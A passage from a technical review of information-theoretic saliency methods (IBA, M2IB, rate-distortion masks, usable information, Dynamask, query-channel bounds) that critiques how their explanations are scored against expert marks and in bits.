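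Zhu and colleagues ran no test against marked regions. They used Confidence Drop and Confidence Increase on three sets of everyday images, with M2IB at $\beta = 0.1$ for the main comparison. In an appendix they also report M2IB for other values of $\beta$. The table gives the Confidence Drop, where lower is better:

| Dataset and input | NIB | M2IB, main comparison | M2IB, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
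| Conceptual Captions, image | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, image | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Flickr8k, image | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Conceptual Captions, text | 0.27 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, text | 0.42 | 2.60 | 1.19 |
| Flickr8k, text | 0.46 | 2.08 | 1.18 |

With a smaller $\beta$, M2IB beats NIB on images in all three datasets, but NIB still does better on text. The measure favours a small $\beta$, because a map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get a perfect score of 0. Confidence Increase corrects for this by giving the same map the worst possible score. On that measure, NIB still did slightly better than M2IB on images, even at $\beta = 0.01$.

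### Deepfake videos

*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) uses IBA to explain two deepfake detectors, one based on single frames and one on the motion between frames. Eight people, mostly computer scientists, named the parts of the face that showed that each of 27 videos was fake. The region they named most often was in the explanation for 63% of the videos with the single-frame detector and 41% with the motion detector.

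There were only six broad categories, including "outside of the face". Three picked at random would include the most popular one half the time, so these figures are weak evidence of agreement. Solopova and colleagues chose the layer by how readable its maps looked and didn't test any other saliency method. They call the measurement in bits IBA's key advantage, but their tests use only highlighted regions.

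### What an expert's mark can establish

If a hospital treats many pneumonia patients and its X-ray machine prints a letter in the corner of every picture, a classifier trained on pictures from several hospitals might learn to recognise pneumonia by that letter. A correct saliency map would then highlight the letter, which is outside the expert's box. Someone who chose a saliency method by its overlap with the boxes might reject the method that produced this map, and would never find out that the classifier relies on the letter.

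Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that even a perfect map can score badly if the model is poor. The chest X-ray study by Khakzar and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They trained two versions of the classifier, one of which gave extra weight to the rarer positive labels. The two were almost equally good at detecting disease, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.788 with the weighting and 0.790 without. Yet the average overlap of their Inverse IBA maps with the boxes was 0.065 with the weighting and 0.024 without. (The comparison of methods gives 0.088 for Inverse IBA, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

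Khakzar and colleagues assume that the maps are right when they conclude that the weighted classifier relies more on the diseased areas. When they use the same boxes to rank saliency methods, they have to assume instead that the classifier relies on the diseased areas. The overlap can't test both assumptions at once. High overlap is some evidence for both if the map is known to depend on the network's weights, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the letter would rarely highlight the disease. Low overlap doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the classifier relies on something other than the disease.

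A method can also score high overlap just because the marked region is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that brain lesions in MRI scans and cancerous cells in tissue images often stand out from their surroundings, as do artificial lesions that researchers insert for testing. Sharp edges may have helped Guided Backpropagation in a similar way in the heat-ratio test. Scoring a simple contrast detector on the same boxes would be a useful control.

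A classifier that uses the right organ may use only part of it. In one of Khakzar and colleagues' X-rays of an enlarged heart, the expert's box surrounds the heart, but Multi-layer IBA marks only its corners. A heart's width can be judged from its edges, so the classifier may need nothing else. Whether such a map agrees with the expert depends on the measure. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses two measures, the share of the total score that lies inside the marked regions and the share of boxes that the map touches. If a map marks a tenth of one box and nothing outside it, both measures are 100%, but the IoU is 10%.

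Researchers could test the map more directly by adding a letter to the training images of one class, checking that the classifier fails without it, and then seeing whether the map highlights it. Zhmoginov and colleagues did something similar with added rectangles.

Expert marks are the right standard when a map is meant to find disease, regardless of which parts of the image the model relied on. For example, *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) uses M2IB maps as prompts for a second model that outlines lung nodules, collapsed lungs, breast nodules and brain tumours. A map that highlighted a printed letter would be useless for this purpose, even if the first model had relied on that letter.

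A map that explains a diagnosis has to help the doctor who reads it, and overlap with a box doesn't measure whether it does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were wrong.

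## Other ways to count the information an explanation uses

IBA measures, in bits, how much signal gets through added noise, and its values are hard to compare between layers or networks. Several other methods measure, for example, how many inputs are enough to determine a classifier's answer, or how much a particular kind of model could learn from the inputs. Some of these methods don't use bits.

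### The smallest set of inputs that fixes the answer

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep a set $S$ of inputs at their real values and fill in all the others at random. If the classifier's score barely changes on average, $S$ contains what mattered. With $\Phi(x)$ for the score on the real image and $\Phi(y)$ for the score on the partly random one, the definitions are

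$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\big)^2\right], \qquad R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S)\le\epsilon\}$$

$R(\epsilon)$ is the size of the smallest set that keeps the average distortion at or below $\epsilon$. Take a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of three pixels are white, and an image with three white pixels. If each pixel that isn't kept is filled at random and is white half the time, keeping no pixels gives a distortion of 0.25, keeping one gives 0.125, and keeping two gives 0 because two white pixels are enough to determine the output.

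The name comes from lossy compression theory, where the rate is a number of bits. Here the rate is the number of inputs in $S$, which can differ a lot from the number of bits they provide. A pixel that is white in half of all images provides 1 bit on average, and one that is white in 90% of them provides 0.47 bits, but each adds 1 to the size of $S$.

Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Macdonald and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set much closer to the smallest than the trivial choice of keeping every input. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out methods that usually work. Theirs replaces the set with a mask $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, mixes each input with random values as IBA does, and minimises

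$$D(\lambda) + \beta\sum_i \lambda_i$$

The penalty adds up mask values instead of bits, so two half-open inputs get the same penalty as one fully open input. IBA would count an average of 1.28 bits for the two half-open inputs together and an infinite amount for the fully open one. To avoid drawing many random fillings, the method treats the values in each layer as Gaussian and passes their means and variances through the network.

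On a handwritten 6, the mask marked an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. Macdonald and colleagues then started from random images and restored pixels in order of score. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, it fell fastest with their method at first, but other methods did better once more pixels had been restored. The test uses nearly the same distortion that the method minimises, so an early lead is unsurprising.

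### The filling is part of the question

In the three-pixel example, suppose the filling is white 90% of the time. With no pixels kept, the classifier still outputs 1 in 97% of cases, and the distortion is 0.014. If the limit is $\epsilon = 0.02$, the smallest set is now empty, although the image and the classifier have not changed.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compares replacing image content with constants, noise, a blurred version or plausible content from a generative network. Only the generative network is meant to produce images like those the classifier was trained on. With the other methods, the explanation may depend on how the classifier behaves on images it would never normally receive.

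However, realistic filling can lead the classifier to the same prediction by itself. Kolek and colleagues tested whether a musical instrument classifier relied on the strength of each frequency or on its phase. For mallet instruments, both scores were low (0.005 and 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1), because the output changed little even when the generative network had replaced the whole signal. They think this suggests that the penalty may need a different weight for each input.

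In another experiment, a network estimated radio signal strength across a city from some measurements and a map with a few buildings missing. It correctly drew a shadow behind one missing building, and Kolek and colleagues wanted to know which inputs led to this. When they replaced all the unselected measurements with estimates from a simpler model, the explanation consisted mainly of measurements inside the shadow. When they replaced only 2.5% that way and set the rest to zero, it also included strong signals just in front of the building. The first method makes the signal map too bright, so the explanation shows the inputs that darken it, while the second leaves most of the signal map dark, so the explanation must also include the inputs that brighten it.

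The answer also depends on what counts as one input. Kolek and colleagues applied the method to pixels and to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of patterns at different scales. A large smooth area needs many pixels but few coefficients. For a photograph of a snail, the pixel version marked the inner shell and part of the head, while the wavelet version kept the shell but not the head.

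### Information that a given model can extract

An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore count information only as far as a chosen family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, can use it to predict the label:

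$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any model in the family can reach given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest that any can reach without $X$. If the family contains every possible model, the result is ordinary mutual information.

A small example of an encrypted label uses $y = 1$ for "monkey" and $y = 0$ for "no monkey", each equally likely. The sender tosses a coin and transmits the result as one bit, followed by the same bit if $y = 0$ or the opposite bit if $y = 1$. Together the two bits determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But logistic regression can only use a weighted sum of the two bits. Although it can classify three of the four equally likely combinations correctly, its cross-entropy never falls below the 1 bit it gets by always predicting 50%, so the usable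 information for logistic regression is zero. With a third value that is 1 whenever the two bits differ, logistic regression can determine the label, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

That violates the data-processing inequality, since the third value is computed from the other two. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage. By Shannon's measure, a network's layers cannot add information about the label, which makes it hard to explain why they help. Usable information can increase, because the layers can turn pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

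The calculation is nearly the same as the lower bound that Alemi and colleagues used for $I[Y;Z]$, the entropy of the label minus a decoder's cross-entropy. Alemi and colleagues treated whatever the decoder missed as an error in the estimate, whereas Xu and colleagues treat whatever the best model in the family misses as information that family can't use. Their definition also makes the quantity easier to estimate. If the family isn't too flexible, the error typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

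Usable information is an average over a dataset, but a saliency map needs a value for one photograph. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a version for single examples in 2022, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates. It compares the probability of the correct label with and without the input:

$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\mathcal V}(y|x)}{p_{\mathcal V}(y)}$$

If the photograph raises the probability of "monkey" from 0.5 to 0.9, it provides 0.85 usable bits. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, it provides −1.32 bits, and the model would have predicted better without it. Unlike IBA's bits, usable bits can therefore show that evidence is misleading.

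### What usable bits per pixel would mean

To score a region this way, one would give the family only that region as input and measure how much better it predicts the label. The score would be in bits of information about the label, and its average could not exceed the label's entropy, so a ten-bit label could not produce an average score of 57,000 bits.

The choice of family would then decide what the map explains. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every network that someone could train on the masked photographs, the map shows where useful evidence lies, whether or not VGG-16 relies on it. For the map to explain VGG-16 itself, the family would have to contain little more than VGG-16 and the option of ignoring the image. But VGG-16 needs something in place of the hidden pixels, so the map would again depend on the choice of filling. The comparison of networks in *Bridging Functional and Representational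 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also depends on the family, because the family determines which transformations may connect the networks' representations.

EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on randomly masked images, comes close to a practical way to measure usable information. Subtracting its cross-entropy on a fixed region from the label's entropy would estimate that region's usable information. The region would have to be the same for every photograph, or chosen without looking at the photograph, because otherwise a flexible family of predictors could learn the label from the mask's shape.

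Dividing the bits between pixels would still require a convention. In the encrypted message, neither of the two bits provides any information alone, but together they provide one bit of information to a family that can compare them. Each bit would score 0 if we add it first, 1 if we add it last, and ½ if we average over both orders.

### Reading mask values as probabilities

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, explain models that read sequences, such as a patient's measurements over 48 hours. Their method, Dynamask, fits a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 for every measurement at every time step. Where the mask is low, it replaces the measurement with a blurred version or an average of its neighbours in time. They interpret $m$ as the probability that the measurement matters, and define the mask information of a group $A$ as

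$$I_M(A) = -\sum_{i\in A}\ln(1-m_i)$$

This formula looks like Shannon's formula for the surprise of an event, with $1-m$ as the event's probability, but it depends only on the mask values. A constant heart rate and a wildly varying one would give the same result if their masks were the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar call $1-m$ a pseudo-probability. They also define a mask entropy, and warn that it isn't the Shannon entropy of the inputs.

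With $m$ in place of $\lambda$, the expression is the first term of IBA's penalty for one activation. The remaining terms account for the noise and for how unusual the activation is. The mask information could therefore approximate real information if Dynamask mixed its inputs with suitable random noise, but it uses blurred values or averages instead. These are fixed combinations of the original values, so anyone who knows the mask can often solve for the originals.

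Crabbé and van der Schaar give an example with two masks over ten inputs. The first has three values of 0.9 and seven of 0, and the second has ten values of 0.5. The table converts their figures to bits and adds the true information that would get through if the inputs were independent Gaussians and the mask mixed them with matching noise:

| Mask | Mask information | Mask entropy | True information with Gaussian noise |
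|---|---|---|---|
| Three values of 0.9, seven of 0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Ten values of 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

They introduced the mask entropy to tell such masks apart. It is low when a mask's values are close to 0 or 1, so it does measure how easy the mask is to read. Neither number measures how much information the model gets from the inputs.

The mask information is also very sensitive to values near 1. Raising $m$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the information, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. To compare Dynamask with other methods, Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale each method's scores to the range 0 to 1 and treat them as a mask. The top score is then always 1, so the information is infinite unless that score is capped below 1, and the result then depends on the cap.

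In one test, exactly one of three inputs determined the label at each time step. Dynamask separated relevant from irrelevant inputs slightly better than Integrated Gradients, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 against 0.91. Its mask information on the relevant inputs was about 45 times as high. Dynamask uses a penalty that pushes values towards 0 and 1, and the rescaled gradient scores have no such penalty, so the factor of 45 mostly reflects how the two methods distribute their scores. Dynamask may well be the better method here, but the evidence for that is the ROC figures rather than the mask information.

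### How many queries an explanation needs

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear function to a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat this as communication over a noisy channel. The unknown explanation is the message, each masked input is one use of the channel, and the fitting procedure is the decoder.

Suppose that $k$ of $d$ features matter and every such set is equally likely. Naming the right set then takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. With $T$ queries, each must supply on average

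$$R = \frac{1}{T}\log_2\binom{d}{k}\ \text{bits}$$

The capacity $C$ is the most information about the explanation that a single query can provide, under the best choice of masks. If $R$ exceeds $C$, the probability of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem grows, for any fitting algorithm. The formal proof allows the masks to depend on the unknown explanation, but it drops a term that is zero only when the masks are independent of the explanation. The term is zero for LIME and KernelSHAP, which draw their masks at random.

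In the main experiment, 2 of 12 features mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so the message identifying the right pair has 6.04 bits. The two features' coefficients were drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the output was the sum of the visible features' coefficients plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a mask shows both features, the signal has a variance of 2, and the Gaussian channel formula gives 3.83 bits per query. By this count, two queries might be enough to identify the pair.

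But those 3.83 bits aren't all about which features matter. A mask that shows all 12 features also gives 3.83 bits, but all of them are about the sum of the two coefficients, so the output would look the same whichever two features mattered. The capacity therefore sets a minimum number of queries for recovery, but using more doesn't guarantee success, even though Karakaya and Ercetin present that number as a sharp boundary in both directions.

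They compared three decoders on the same queries. The best one, exhaustive search, tries all 66 pairs and keeps the pair that fits best. Its success rate rose sharply near the point where their estimate of the total information passed 6.04 bits. Lasso, the sparse regression that LIME-type methods use, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, their stand-in for KernelSHAP, needed the most, as expected, since it estimates all 12 coefficients and can't determine them uniquely from fewer than 12 queries. In the gap between exhaustive search and Lasso, the queries contain enough information to identify the right pair, but Lasso often misses it. Karakaya and Ercetin plot this gap as a shaded region but don't give its size in queries. Exhaustive search isn't a practical way to close the gap, because the number of sets to try soon becomes enormous.

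They also divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more segments while keeping the number of queries at 300. The simulated model responded only to the brightness of the face. With few segments, the fitted map showed the face clearly, but it deteriorated as the number approached 150 and collapsed around 300.

Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to the growing entropy of the explanation, but the decoder is probably the main cause. With five relevant segments, going from 60 segments to 600 raises the entropy only from 22 to 39 bits. The decoder they used here, ridge regression, has to estimate one coefficient per segment, so it would be expected to have trouble near 300 segments. A finer division also splits the face into more pieces, which raises the entropy faster, but their formula omits this effect because it keeps the number of relevant segments fixed.

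Either way, a user with a few hundred queries should ask about a few dozen regions, not thousands of pixels. The limit doesn't apply directly to IBA, which receives gradients from each run instead of a single output.

### One photograph with two dogs

Suppose a photograph is divided into 12 regions and shows two dogs, each filling one region. The classifier outputs 1 for "dog" if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise.

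The rate-distortion answer is one region, which can be either the left dog or the right dog. This assumes that the filling for hidden regions contains no dogs. If a generative network paints a dog into each hidden region half the time, hiding both dogs gives a distortion of only 0.125, and a user who tolerates that much would get an empty set.

To measure usable information, we need a collection of photographs. Suppose half of them show a dog in each of these two regions, the rest show no dogs, and the family of models can recognise a dog. Each region alone then provides 1 bit about the label, and the two together also provide 1 bit. If the map scores each region alone, the scores add up to 2 bits, although the label contains only 1. Both regions get zero if the map instead scores each one by the information lost by removing it.

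Mask information depends on which mask the optimisation finds. A mask with 0.99 on the left dog and 0 on the right has 4.6 nats, and so does a mask with 0.9 on both. A reader therefore can't tell from this number whether the map shows one dog or two.

In the query channel, the explanation is the pair of regions that can affect the output, so both dogs belong to it. Each query returns a 0 or a 1, which provides at most 1 bit, so identifying one pair out of 66 with certainty takes at least seven queries. The linear function that LIME or KernelSHAP would fit can't describe the result exactly, because the effect of showing one dog depends on whether the other is visible. Karakaya and Ercetin found that such interactions between features can leave errors even without random noise. The best least-squares fit over the four combinations of visible dogs gives each dog a coefficient of ½, with an intercept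 of ¼. It predicts 0.75 for one dog and 1.25 for two, while the classifier outputs 1 in both cases.
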